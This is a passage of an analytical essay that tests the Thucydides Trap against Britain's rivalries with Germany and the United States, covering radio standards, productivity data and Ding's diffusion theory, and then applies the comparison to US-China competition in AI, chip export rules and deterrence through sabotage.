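Ideology may have harmed relations with Germany as much as it helped relations with America. The National Interest's *China and America* argues that British liberalism contributed to a "perception spiral" that made Germany look implacably hostile and more threatening than it was. Schake admits that her idea of sameness is impressionistic and that a single peaceful transition cannot prove it. Archival evidence suggests that British ministers gave way to the United States because Britain was overstretched and they expected to lose a war, and that a feeling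 of kinship made this much easier for the public to accept.

### Do these explanations carry over to China?

Asquith's example of a fleet too far away to matter was an imaginary squadron of Chinese dreadnoughts. Distance still makes it harder for China and the United States to threaten each other's territory. But American forces and allies are close to China, much as the British were once close to the United States, and Britain kept the peace by withdrawing. Chan recommends something similar. According to Ja Ian Chong, another reviewer in DiCicco and colleagues, Chan wants Washington to reduce its support for Taiwan and accept Chinese claims in the South and East China Seas. Americans who consider these interests vital will not see them as similar to the issues on which Britain gave way, such as a canal and the border of British Guiana.

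The United States also has allies to help it resist. Schake calls this the most important difference from the British case, because China's neighbours prefer the existing order and choose to stay on the American side. Their support may deter China, but it also means the United States lacks one of Britain's reasons for giving way. It lacks another because it faces no stronger rival closer to home. On Allison's explanation, Washington therefore has less reason to compromise than London had.

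Scholars disagree about whether China is satisfied with the existing order. Chan thinks it has mostly accepted that order and that the United States has done more to change it, while Tadeusz Kugler points to China's naval building, border clashes with India and seizures in the South China Sea. Schake sees no sense of sameness between China and the United States. She expects a violent transition if China keeps rising without becoming more liberal, though she doubts it can keep rising that way. Allison thinks war would almost certainly follow if China behaved as Roosevelt's America did.

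The First Sea Lord's argument is more reassuring, since nuclear weapons give both governments good reason to regard a war as unwinnable. But the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro, who urged Washington in a Cato Unbound essay to avoid a transition altogether, would consider even a peaceful outcome like Britain's a failure. After the First World War, Britain learned what losing first place could mean when the Americans pressed it into a naval agreement that made it give up ships it wanted to keep.

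### What does the pair show about power shifts?

The United States overtook Britain by a wider margin than Germany did, yet Britain did not fight it, so the danger of war does not simply rise with the size of the overtaking. American growth clearly did affect British policy, however. Selborne wanted to avoid a quarrel because he had worked out what the Americans could afford to build. The same kind of pressure led Britain to outbuild Germany but to retreat from the Caribbean, where it saw no prospect of winning.

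Britain did not start a preventive war against either country. By 1904 it was too late to fight the Americans with any hope of success, and Britain could keep its lead over Germany by building more ships. Both decisions are consistent with the theory of preventive war, but not with the general claim that ruling powers attack when they feel threatened.

The comparison is a limited test because Germany and America differed in many ways besides their growth rates, and because the two outcomes were connected. Britain gave way to the United States partly to free its forces for use in the other hemisphere. Allison asks whether Britain would have been so tolerant of the Americans without its rivals in Europe, and it may well not have been. The war of 1914 also had causes other than Britain's refusal to grant Germany what it had granted the United States.

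Allison's thesis fits both cases better if it is limited to power shifts in which the rising state threatens something the ruling state will not give up. This narrower version would be hard to use for forecasting, because a ruling state may not know what it will refuse to give up until a crisis comes, as was true of the British cabinet in 1914.

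## Was technology part of the Anglo-German rivalry?

Britain and Germany competed over radio, science and finance as well as battleships. In *Beijing's Bismarckian Ghosts*, Brunnermeier, Doshi and James (2018) find an "uncanny resemblance" between that rivalry and the one between the United States and China. They complain that most writing on great-power rivalry is about military affairs. They also wanted to persuade Washington, then entering a trade war, that tariffs are a poor weapon against a state that competes in subtler ways.

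### The economic parallel

In both cases, they argue, a rising autocracy that directed and protected its industries challenged a democracy that relied on free markets. Bismarck quoted the economist Friedrich List against British laissez-faire. German banks guided companies, promoted mergers and paid for strategic infrastructure, while British banks left industry to organise itself. German consuls worked hard to promote exports. The resemblance is partly deliberate. Li Hongzhang, a leading nineteenth-century Chinese general and official, kept a photograph of Bismarck in his study, and China later modelled its development banks on Germany's.

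Germany and China both quickly overtook their rivals in GDP. Germany's GDP was 67 per cent of Britain's in 1871 and had overtaken it by 1908. China's was 25 per cent of America's in 1990 and had overtaken it by 2014, after adjusting for differences in prices. Income per person stayed lower in both rising countries than in their rivals, but the gap was much wider for China. German income per person was 74 per cent of the British level in 1913, while China's was only 25 per cent of the American level in 2016.

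Brunnermeier and colleagues think the clash of economic systems made the narrowing gap more alarming, because the British felt that Germany was cheating. Trade barriers can't have been the main reason for the antagonism, though. *Openness And Britain's Productivity Performance, 1870-1990* (Broadberry, 2001) puts the average tariff on a range of British exports in 1903 at 25 per cent in Germany and 73 per cent in the United States, yet Britain was making one concession after another to the United States in those same years.

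The article's warning about tariffs also comes from a later period. Doshi's own summary of *Beijing's Bismarckian Ghosts* includes the lesson that British tariffs drove small European states toward Germany. Joseph Chamberlain began campaigning for tariffs in 1903, but Britain kept to free trade until after the First World War, and his son Neville introduced the general tariff in 1932. The lesson may be a good argument against taxing allies' exports, but it concerns the 1930s and doesn't help explain how the rivalry developed before 1914.

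### How Germany challenged Marconi

The paper's best example from before 1914 is radio. The Italian engineer Guglielmo Marconi, with the support of the Royal Navy, built a radio network that gave Britain a near-monopoly. Britain also had 60 per cent of the world's undersea telegraph cables. A German company or ministry sending a message overseas was therefore likely to depend on the British.

Kaiser Wilhelm II approved state support for German engineers, who copied Marconi's designs, patented them in Germany and built their own networks with money from military contracts. But Marconi's sets had a longer range, and many more ships and coastal stations already used them. He exploited this lead with a policy of "non-intercommunication", under which his operators would not exchange messages with anyone using another make of radio. A shipping line that bought German equipment risked being unable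 to talk to most of the world, so German lines tended to prefer Marconi's. Economists call this a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

Two large German electrical companies, Siemens & Halske and AEG, were working on competing systems. Wilhelm decreed that they should join forces because their rivalry was helping Marconi towards a worldwide monopoly. German History Intersections' *Telefunken Advertisement (before 1914)* dates their joint company, Telefunken, to 1903. The government banned Marconi's equipment in some cases. Germany also sold its own systems in South America and Africa, which brought in revenue and gave it a chance to set the standard there. These measures did not drive Marconi out, even in Germany. A company he had founded in Brussels also equipped German steamers, according to a volume Telefunken published for its twenty-fifth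 anniversary.

Brunnermeier and colleagues present diplomacy as the method that succeeded after the others had failed. But Germany seems to have tried them all at the same time, because it called its first radio conference in August 1903, the year Siemens & Halske and AEG set up Telefunken. Nine countries attended the conference, whose proceedings Neilson (1904) translated as *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy*. The German chairman attacked Marconi's company directly and warned of a "guerre de tous contre tous" (a war of all against all) unless governments prevented a monopoly and stopped stations from interfering with one another. Germany's draft rules, which survive in the archives of the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, would have penalised firms that refused to communicate with ships using a different system. Britain and Italy led the opposition,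 but the conference still agreed on principles for a treaty.

The treaty came out of a second conference in Berlin in October 1906. The fullest account is *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906), a report by the American ambassador, who was also a delegate. Germany proposed that coastal stations and ships be required to exchange telegrams whatever system each used. Opponents replied that different systems could not communicate effectively. The Americans answered that their navy was already using eight systems and had spent three years testing them together.

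Britain's contracts with Marconi also prohibited it from exchanging messages with stations that used other equipment. The conference adopted the German rule unchanged but let governments exempt particular coastal stations if they built others nearby that would serve everyone. Seventeen countries, including Germany and the United States, declared they would not use this exemption.

The American delegates then demanded the same rule for messages between ships. They were alone at first, and the chief British delegate told them that his side would fight "tooth and nail", but the Americans won by an almost unanimous vote. To keep Britain from walking out, the conference put the rule into a separate agreement, which Britain and Italy could decline to sign. ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Berlin, 1906)* records this additional agreement alongside the first international radio convention,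 which took effect in July 1908.

Brunnermeier and colleagues write that the conference prohibited Marconi's policy, which overstates both how complete the victory was and how much of it was Germany's. Tower had an obvious reason to play up the American contribution in a report to Washington, but he also credited Germany for its cooperation. His report suggests that the United States and Germany, the two rising powers, worked together to defeat Britain, the ruling power.

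The sides in Berlin did not match those of 1914 either. France and Russia came to support the American proposal, while Italy, formally Germany's ally, sided with Britain because it too had a contract with Marconi. Governments evidently chose their positions on radio without considering who their allies would be in a war.

Brunnermeier and colleagues see China repeating much of the German strategy through state contracts, bans on foreign products, forced mergers and sales to poorer countries. They advise Washington to copy the part that worked best, which was settling technical standards through agreements with other countries. The advice makes sense, but Germany found a coalition in 1906 because so many countries disliked Marconi's terms. The United States could not count on similar resentment of Chinese equipment if that equipment were cheap and worked with everyone else's.

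The 1906 radio convention barely restricted military stations and did not cover cables. When war came, Britain cut Germany's cables, forced its messages on to lines under British control and read them. One was the Zimmermann telegram, a German offer of an alliance to Mexico, which helped bring the United States into the war in 1917. Germany had been right to worry about depending on British networks, but its better position in commercial radio gave it little protection because the convention's rules helped only while its signatories were at peace.

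### Copying, science and finance

German industry learned a great deal by copying Britain. In the 1780s Frederick the Great sent the head of Prussia's mining agency, Count von Reden, to England to learn the latest techniques, and invited the brother of the ironmaster John Wilkinson to manage a royal ironworks. In the 1830s Alfred Krupp, later famous for his steel and guns, disguised himself as a travelling aristocrat to look around British ironworks. Most of these examples are from long before Germany challenged Britain. By the late nineteenth century German firms were ahead in many fields and had less to steal, though radio was an important exception.

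Germany owed more of its later success to education. The state funded universities and technical schools generously, and by the middle of the century the country had a clear lead in science, especially chemistry and physics. Brunnermeier and colleagues count 100 Nobel prizes in the sciences between 1901 and 1932, of which Germans won 33, Britons 18 and Americans 6. The count leaves little doubt that Germany was stronger in science, but it is a rough guide to what German industry could do in 1914, because it runs well past the war and the prizes reward brilliant individuals.

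The paper finds no German counterpart to Made in China 2025, a Chinese programme to catch up in ten industries, from batteries to biological medicines. The programme combined state-owned companies, subsidies, purchases of foreign firms and theft on an unprecedented scale. One fund for computer chips alone had tens of billions of dollars. The lack of a German counterpart is a serious gap in the parallel, because the comparison is mainly about technology policy.

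They also note that Germany had nothing like China's huge holdings of American government debt. Those holdings give China less power than it might seem, since selling them suddenly would hurt China too.

Britain had the advantage in finance. London firms financed and insured much of the world's trade, and British planners used information that passed through them to work out which raw materials Germany and Austria-Hungary could not do without. During a crisis over Morocco in 1911, France helped organise an attack on the German stock exchange to push Berlin towards a compromise. Since 1907, the Hamburg banker Max Warburg had been promoting reforms that would let German traders finance their shipments at home instead of through London. China has similar reasons for building payment systems that the United States does not control.

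Germany's railway to Baghdad, which was meant to continue to the Persian Gulf, was partly a way to bypass the British navy. London and Berlin had reached an agreement over it by June 1914, eight years after their compromise over radio. Both quarrels gave each government reasons to distrust the other, but diplomats could settle them, and disputes over patents and radio contracts did not cause the war in 1914. The economic contest may well resemble today's more closely than the naval one does, so it is a better guide to how the United States and China will compete than to whether they will fight.

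### Why Ding looks at who used the technology

American scientists won only six of those hundred Nobel prizes, yet the United States, not Germany, became the world's leading economy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers an explanation in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

Ding argues against the idea that countries rise by dominating leading sectors, the new, fast-growing industries of their day. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes a standard version from the political scientist Daniel Drezner, that great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Around 1900 those sectors were chemicals and electrical equipment. German companies excelled at both, so on this view Germany was the obvious challenger to Britain.

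In *Research*, a set of summaries of his own work, Ding instead emphasizes diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and depend on many complementary inventions. These technologies do little for a country's productivity until many ordinary firms have learned to use them.

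In the ChinaTalk interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding says that revolutionary technologies have often taken four or five decades to spread, and uses electricity to explain why. Factories used to run all their machines from one central steam engine through shafts and belts. They gained little from electricity until they gave each machine its own power supply and rearranged the factory floor. They also needed power stations, steam turbines and people who understood the equipment.

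Ding treats interchangeable manufacture as the main general-purpose technology of the years from 1870 to 1914. Manufacturers used precise machine tools to make parts uniform enough to fit any copy of a product. American firms applied the method to sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods. Germany had better research centres, which Ding compares to DeepMind, but the United States had closer links between researchers, entrepreneurs and working engineers. It also had land-grant universities, founded with public land, which taught practical mechanical engineering across the country. Ding calls such training "skill infrastructure" and thinks it mattered more than having the most brilliant inventors.

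He finds the same pattern in other periods. Britain led the first industrial revolution because it had many competent mechanics who could put iron machinery to use in one trade after another. James Watt alone would not have been enough. The Soviet Union trained huge numbers of scientists and launched Sputnik, but its planned economy was bad at spreading computers. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s and reached about 90 per cent of American productivity, then stalled, partly because it trained too few software engineers. Japan is the most useful case for choosing between the two theories, because the leading-sector view implies that it should have overtaken the United States.

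### Do the productivity figures support him?

Broadberry's figures for output per worker allow a direct comparison of the three countries. The British level in each year is 100.

| | c. 1870 | c. 1890 | c. 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, every sector | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| United States, whole economy | 90 | 94 | 118 |
| United States, industry | 154 | 165 | 194 |
| United States, services | 86 | 84 | 107 |
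| Germany, whole economy | 60 | 61 | 76 |
| Germany, industry | 86 | 93 | 122 |
| Germany, services | 66 | 72 | 81 |

The United States passed Britain in productivity in the 1890s. Germany was still about a quarter behind Britain on the eve of the war and did not overtake it until the 1960s. That gap closely matches the figure for German income per person in Brunnermeier and colleagues. Germany's economy had become larger than Britain's because Germany had more people.

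These numbers fit Ding's claim that German science did not produce economic leadership. They support his explanation for the American success less clearly. *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* (Broadberry 1998) concluded that both countries overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of farming and improving their services. The American lead in industry was 154 in about 1870 and only 163 in 1990. If machine tools explained the American success, one would expect the main gains to be in manufacturing.

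Broadberry's conclusion covers 120 years, but Ding's case covers only the first forty. Between 1870 and 1910, productivity in American industry rose by about a quarter relative to British industry, and services made a similar gain. Machine-making could therefore account for a good part, though not all, of the American advance before the war. The shift out of farming also contributed. Half of American workers worked in farming in 1870 and about a third in 1910, and moving people into more productive jobs raises the national average without any new technology.

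The timing is another difficulty for Ding's argument. Broadberry and Irwin found in *Labor Productivity in Britain and America During the Nineteenth Century* that the United States already had a substantial lead in industrial productivity by 1840, long before the period in which Ding says the decisive change took place. He could reply that a technology takes decades to spread, and that the national economy benefited only once the lead in manufacturing had reached enough industries. But a longer delay makes it harder to show which cause produced the result.

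American workers also had more and more equipment. When Broadberry measures productivity using capital as well as labour, the United States is still about 10 per cent behind Britain in 1910. Much of its advantage in output per worker therefore came from investment. This doesn't refute Ding's argument, because firms have to buy machines to adopt them, but it suggests that engineering schools explain only part of the American advantage.

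*Comparative Productivity in British and German Manufacturing Before World War II* (Broadberry and Burhop, 2007) complicates the contrast further by comparing individual industries in about 1907. Output per worker in manufacturing as a whole was roughly equal in the two countries, but Germany was 39 per cent ahead in metals and engineering and 14 per cent ahead in chemicals and related products, while Britain had a large lead in textiles, food, drink and tobacco. The paper's estimate for all industry, including mining, puts Germany only 2 per cent ahead, well below the 22 per cent in the table for 1911.

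Germany's strengths were thus concentrated in a few heavy industries, much as Ding's account requires. But the evidence on its two most celebrated industries, chemicals and electrical engineering, is thin. The German figure for general chemicals comes from firms with fewer than 5,000 workers, and the engineering sample includes metal producers and car makers but no electrical companies.

### What do the critics say?

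In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Ding answered four sets of reviewers of his book. Drezner, whose older summary of the leading-sector view Ding was challenging, is now persuaded that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors. But he thinks Ding's theory works only in retrospect, because nobody can be sure which technology is general-purpose until it has spread, and by then the advice comes too late.

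Ding replies that researchers can make a reasonable guess in advance. One method is to find patents that use a technology's vocabulary and count how many fields they belong to. A technology that appears in many fields early on is a good candidate. This is a fair answer, but the method would be more convincing if someone had used it to forecast a technology's economic effects and later checked whether the forecast was right.

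Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make a similar complaint about Ding's concept of skill infrastructure. He does not specify beforehand which kinds of schools and institutions will succeed, so he risks calling them effective because the technology spread. Power transition theory has the same problem with dissatisfaction. Ding accepts their criticism and points out that the institutions have changed over time, from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, while their purpose has stayed the same. That purpose gives future researchers something to look for, but it is still too loose to count as a test.

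Drezner also finds the book "devoid of politics". New technologies create losers, who may resist them, and Ding says little about how governments deal with that resistance. Wei and Solingen add that governments can deliberately block a technology, citing American opposition to renewable energy. Ding agrees that this needs more work. He suggests that support for diffusion is politically weak because its benefits are spread thinly across the economy, whereas a single favoured industry has a strong incentive to lobby for help.

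The historian Victor Seow questions how anyone knows that a technology has spread. Governments decide what to count as adoption, and a system that impresses officials in the capital may work badly where people use it. His point applies especially to comparisons between rivals, which tend to rely on whatever each government chooses to publish.

David Kang thinks Ding overlooks population. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it could not have matched American output without becoming much more productive per person. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of American productivity per person to match American output. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a poor country must spend much of its income on feeding and policing its people. By his figures, Japan at its peak had 71 per cent of American GDP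 and about 85 per cent of American GDP per person. He puts China's GDP at around 65 per cent of America's, apparently at market exchange rates, so on his measure China has not overtaken the United States, as Brunnermeier and colleagues say it did in 2014.

Germany had overtaken Britain by 1908 in total output, which Kang compares, but not if efficiency is also required, as Ding does. British ministers were worried about the German fleet while German productivity was still three-quarters of Britain's, a level at which a large economy with strong heavy industry could pay for battleships. Ding's measure seems better for predicting which country will lead the world economy in the long run, and Kang's for predicting which will be able to threaten its neighbours sooner.

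### The rival Britain did not fight

Britain fought Germany, which had the stronger science, but reconciled with the United States, which was pulling ahead economically. If being overtaken in productivity drove ruling powers to war, we would expect Britain to have fought the United States.

The Thucydides Trap depends on a rising power but does not specify what kind of rise is dangerous. Ding's theory exposes this ambiguity, although it is not meant to explain which countries go to war. Allison's evidence on Germany is mostly about manufacturing output, steel and ships. These are good measures of what a country can soon put into a war, but they were poor predictors of which country would lead the world economy for the rest of the century.

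A leading sector can matter for war even if it matters less for growth. Armies and navies need steel, explosives and radios, and Germany was good at making them. *Engines of Power* (2023), by Ding and Allan Dafoe, argues that the most profound military changes nevertheless come from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and that these changes arrive late and favour countries with a broad industrial base. If this is right, a government that watches only the newest weapons and industries will notice some threats too early and others too late.

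How fast a technology spreads also affects the case for preventive war. One that takes forty years to spread will usually shift power gradually, which leaves more time to adjust but does not remove the danger. But a government that expects a breakthrough to take effect quickly may feel pressure to fight early, much as German generals did over Russia's new railways, even if the breakthrough turns out to spread slowly.

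### What does Ding infer for artificial intelligence?

Ding expects AI to be a general-purpose technology, and he thinks the contest between the United States and China will depend on which country uses it more widely. In his book, he judged that the United States was better placed to train the necessary people. China scores well on research spending, scientific papers and patents, but in a 2023 paper he argued that it has a "diffusion deficit" and is far from being a scientific and technological superpower. He told ChinaTalk that Americans have repeatedly overestimated their rivals, first the Soviet Union and then Japan, by looking at what those countries could invent.

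Ding therefore argues that the United States should train many more people who can adapt existing AI models to particular businesses, which may mean funding community colleges as well as elite universities. He also recommends giving small firms and ordinary universities better access to computing power, and says vouchers could help small companies learn from the most advanced ones. In the roundtable, Ding says that policymakers are instead fixated on stopping the latest inventions from leaking to China. He particularly objects to turning away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

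Ding's own book attributes 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to rising productivity. Kang concludes from this figure that China may be better at absorbing technology than Ding's assessment implies. China was adopting methods that already existed elsewhere, which is what diffusion means.

Ding's argument also assumes that AI will spread roughly as electricity and computers did. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed him for ChinaTalk, doubts that the delays those technologies faced still apply, since the United States now has a nationally integrated economy and investors eager to fund new technology. He worries more that rapid change will provoke a political reaction. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate and could drive its own diffusion. Electric motors could not redesign the factories that needed them, but if AI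 systems can do much of the work of adapting themselves to new uses, a shortage of engineers will matter less, and the country with the best models may gain a larger advantage than Germany got from its chemists.

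## How has the Trap been applied to AI?

Ding asks which country will use AI more widely. Allison had earlier asked when China would overtake the United States in AI. The National Interest published his first answer in December 2019. He wrote that he had spent a year working with "a prominent leader in the technology industry", whom he did not name. The essay reappeared as *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (Allison and Schmidt, 2020), with Eric Schmidt as second author. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was then chairing a commission on AI that Congress had set up.

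### Allison and Schmidt's warning

The essay describes a "Thucydidean rivalry" between a rising China and a ruling United States, and cites many measures of China's rise. WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, while Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States. In 2018 China filed two and a half times as many AI patents as the United States, and in 2019 it had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers to the United States' 116. Allison and Schmidt concluded that China was already a "full-spectrum peer competitor". They expected the United States to keep a narrow lead for about five years before China caught up and quickly moved ahead.

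They thought China would have the advantage if the 2020s were mainly about applying known methods, because it had more data and more people to clean it. If breakthroughs mattered more, they expected the United States to lead because it could recruit from the whole world. They also wrote that brain power matters more in AI than computing power, a judgement that now looks wrong.

Allison and Schmidt feared that AI would tighten the Communist Party's control at home and make its form of government attractive abroad. They also worried about a military surprise, because the country that leads in AI will be the first to learn which existing weapons are obsolete. Their example is the submarine. In 1914, after Britain had spent its money on battleships, a single German U-boat sank three British cruisers in one morning. But Britain had more submarines than Germany when the war began, and its battleships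 kept the German fleet in harbour for most of the war, which weakens the example.

Allison and Schmidt's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons matters most for the Trap. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually reached a point at which neither could attack without being destroyed itself, and this made both more careful. Allison and Schmidt could not find a similarly stable point in an AI race. They still called it a race that the United States "can and must win", although they wanted the two governments to look for safer alternatives together.

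Allison then led a longer study, *The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021), for the Belfer Center's Avoiding Great Power War Project. According to a summary by the British Chamber Shanghai (2021), the study covered six fields, including AI, 5G, quantum information and semiconductors, and found that China had displaced the United States as the top high-tech manufacturer in 2020. The South China Morning Post reported its finding that China was already first in some races and would overtake the United States in others "within the next decade" if nothing changed.

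According to Harvard Kennedy School, this study and its companions on economic, military and diplomatic rivalry began as memos for the change of president after the 2020 election. They were meant to prompt a new administration to act. This makes the forecasts harder to judge, because if China fails to overtake the United States, it may be because Washington heeded the warning and restricted China's access to chips.

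### From arms control to AI empires

Allison wrote his next essay on AI, *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023), with the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger. They drew their lessons from the nuclear age and did not mention Thucydides. Only the United States and China, they wrote, had the talent, institutions and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. This, they argued, gave the two countries a short period to agree on limits before AI became part of every country's defences. They urged President Biden and Xi Jinping to meet and discuss AI, and proposed a joint group of scientists to advise them and, eventually, an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

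Kissinger and Allison had no faith in a pause on AI development or in a world body with power over it. They argued that no great power had ever given up a new technology that it feared a competitor might use against it. This claim still leaves room for restraint, since rivals can limit a technology without giving it up. Kissinger and Allison's own examples include the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences.

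They also explained why AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies were far ahead of governments, AI was advancing too fast for negotiations that took decades, and software cannot be counted like warheads. All three obstacles remain, but the essay treats the rivalry as manageable because the two leading powers share some interests. This is nearly the opposite of the Thucydides Trap, in which one power's growth frightens the other into war, even though Allison contributed to both.

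Schmidt returned to the subject in October 2026 in a *Foreign Affairs* essay with the historian Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford (Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt, 2026). They call the United States the established hegemon and note that people often see China as the challenger, but they describe both as empires. Frontier AI needs energy, minerals, advanced chips and huge amounts of capital, and a few American and Chinese companies control most of what results. Other countries depend on models they cannot inspect and that a supplier could withdraw overnight.

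They compare this with the British Empire, which they say drew its power less from territory than from coaling stations, sea routes, telegraph cables and London finance. Germany's worry about British cables before 1914 fits the comparison well. But the comparison raises a problem for the Trap, because on this account China is already a ruling power for the countries that depend on it.

The essay's main historical example is HMS *Dreadnought*, which outclassed Britain's older battleships and so gave Germany a chance to catch up. The race that followed nearly doubled British naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as a Liberal government was introducing old-age pensions. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt therefore suspect that the contest between Washington and Beijing will be decided by who can pay for it rather than by who first builds a machine as capable as a person. They think a great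 power can manage two of technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare, but will struggle to manage all three. In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than it spent on defence.

Britain's naval race with Germany supports their point about money better than their point about technology. The *Dreadnought* reset the competition, but Britain still outbuilt Germany, whose government found it much harder to raise new revenue. In a short response, the economist Andrew Watt doubts the financial argument. He says that debt is not a crushing burden for a state that borrows in a currency it issues, and that the need for real resources should be kept separate from questions of debt and investment capital.

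This essay also uses the Trap differently from Allison's book. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt write that empires rarely fall to a challenger and more often exhaust themselves defending what they have. They treat Taiwan's chip industry as a possible cause of war, but the danger they discuss most is overspending, which a country can do without any rival overtaking it.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in China has asked whether AI undermines the Trap altogether. In *Beyond the Thucydides Trap*, which Fudan posted in English in July 2026, Cai (2025) argues that AI adds to military and economic power and so intensifies the old competition over resources, rules and reputation. But Cai argues that it also ties the two countries together through supply chains, shared dangers and cross-border research communities. Cai expects the result to be "symbiotic competition", in which a complete break would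 do either side too much harm.

Britain and Germany were also close trading partners, yet they went to war in 1914. Cai advises China to become more self-sufficient in technology while deepening cooperation abroad, but the more self-sufficient China becomes, the less it will lose if that cooperation ends.

### Who is who in the AI version?

Most of these writers do not set out the parallel in full, so the table assembles it from their texts and compares it with the Anglo-German case.

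| Part of the Trap | Britain and Germany | The United States and China in AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the ruling power leads in | The seas | Frontier models, advanced chips and compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI |
| Signs of the rise | Steel output, large warships | Model quality, compute, patents, electricity, adoption |
| What the ruling power fears | A fleet that could threaten its survival | Military surprise; the spread of an authoritarian model |
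| What the rising power fears | An attack before its fleet is ready | Losing access to chips and falling permanently behind |
| What the ruling power does | Builds more ships and settles disputes with France and Russia | Restricts chips and acts against copying |
| What the rising power does | Builds ships, copies Marconi's radios | Builds its own chips, learns from American models |
| What could start a war | A quarrel between other states that draws both in | A crisis over Taiwan; an attack on a rival's AI projects |

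The comparison works best for chip controls. A new American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Earlier controls had stopped Chinese labs from importing Nvidia's best chips, so the labs had been using them in data centres abroad. Moonshot, the Chinese lab that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times (November 2026).

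The rule follows the logic of a power that wants to slow a rival's growth while it still can, but it may speed up that growth in the long run. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, says that Chinese policymakers now have reason to push harder for a fully self-reliant chip industry. *The AI Race Through a Geopolitical Lens* (INSEAD Knowledge, 2025), which applies the Trap to AI directly, argues that earlier controls had already spurred Chinese companies to innovate, citing DeepSeek's models and Huawei's chips. If this is right, the controls give the United States more time now but less influence over China later.

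American officials are also worried about distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters (November 2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

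The dispute over distillation resembles the one over Germany's copying of Marconi's radios. The radio dispute caused much resentment, but neither Britain nor Germany considered fighting over it. Nobody has suggested that distillation by itself would lead to war either.

Neither the chip rule nor the accusations prove that Washington fears being overtaken, because governments also restrict sales to rivals that are falling behind. The United States kept advanced computers from the Soviet Union in the 1980s, when Soviet computing was years behind and not catching up. Such measures would be evidence for the Trap only if they became stricter as China caught up and looser as it dropped back, and nobody has shown that they do.

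The comparison also treats each country as a single competitor, although companies do most of the competing. The Council on Foreign Relations puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, while Washington spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. No American official decides how large the next model will be, whereas the British government chose how many dreadnoughts to build. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers, with money and physical supplies as the only real limits on either. Some of the speed that alarms Beijing therefore comes from competition among American companies.

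Most writers think a war could start over Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* explains that American leadership in AI depends on the island's supply chain. A newer idea is that an attack on a rival's AI projects could start a war, which comes from the belief that AI could change the balance of power very quickly.

### Could AI shift power suddenly?

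Economic growth usually shifts power slowly enough for both sides to adjust. The strongest argument for applying the Trap to AI is that a breakthrough might shift power too quickly for that. If one country built systems that greatly improved its weapons, cyberattacks and further research, its rival might have only months to respond. Like any declining power, the rival could not rely on promises of restraint. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* extends Fearon's theory to this situation.

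Schmidt has come closest to making the argument in public. In *HOW THE U.S. CAN LEAD*, an article for *Time*, Schmidt (2025) wrote that artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or surpasses human thinking, could shift the global balance of power. He had gone further earlier that year in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that if a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centres.

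Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and hope it will deter anyone from trying. In effect, Schmidt had found the equilibrium that he and Allison could not find in 2020, but it is much less stable than nuclear deterrence. That works because each side can be nearly certain how the other would respond, whereas a government planning sabotage would have to know how close its rival was to a breakthrough, where the work was being done and whether an attack would stop it.

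The argument depends heavily on forecasts, because two governments looking at the same technology could reach opposite decisions if their advisers disagree about when a breakthrough will arrive. In Powell's model of preventive war, if fighting would destroy 20 per cent of what the two sides are competing for, a state attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points before the next bargain. Suppose a rival's breakthrough would lower a state's chance of winning by 60 points. A government that thinks the breakthrough is as likely as not to arrive before the next bargain expects to lose 30 points, so it attacks. A government that puts the probability at one in five expects to lose 12 points, so it waits.

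In this model, a nuclear war would surely destroy so much that no forecast could justify an attack. The argument is therefore more convincing for sabotage than for open war, since a government can hope to limit the damage that follows from sabotage. The danger is that the other side may escalate.

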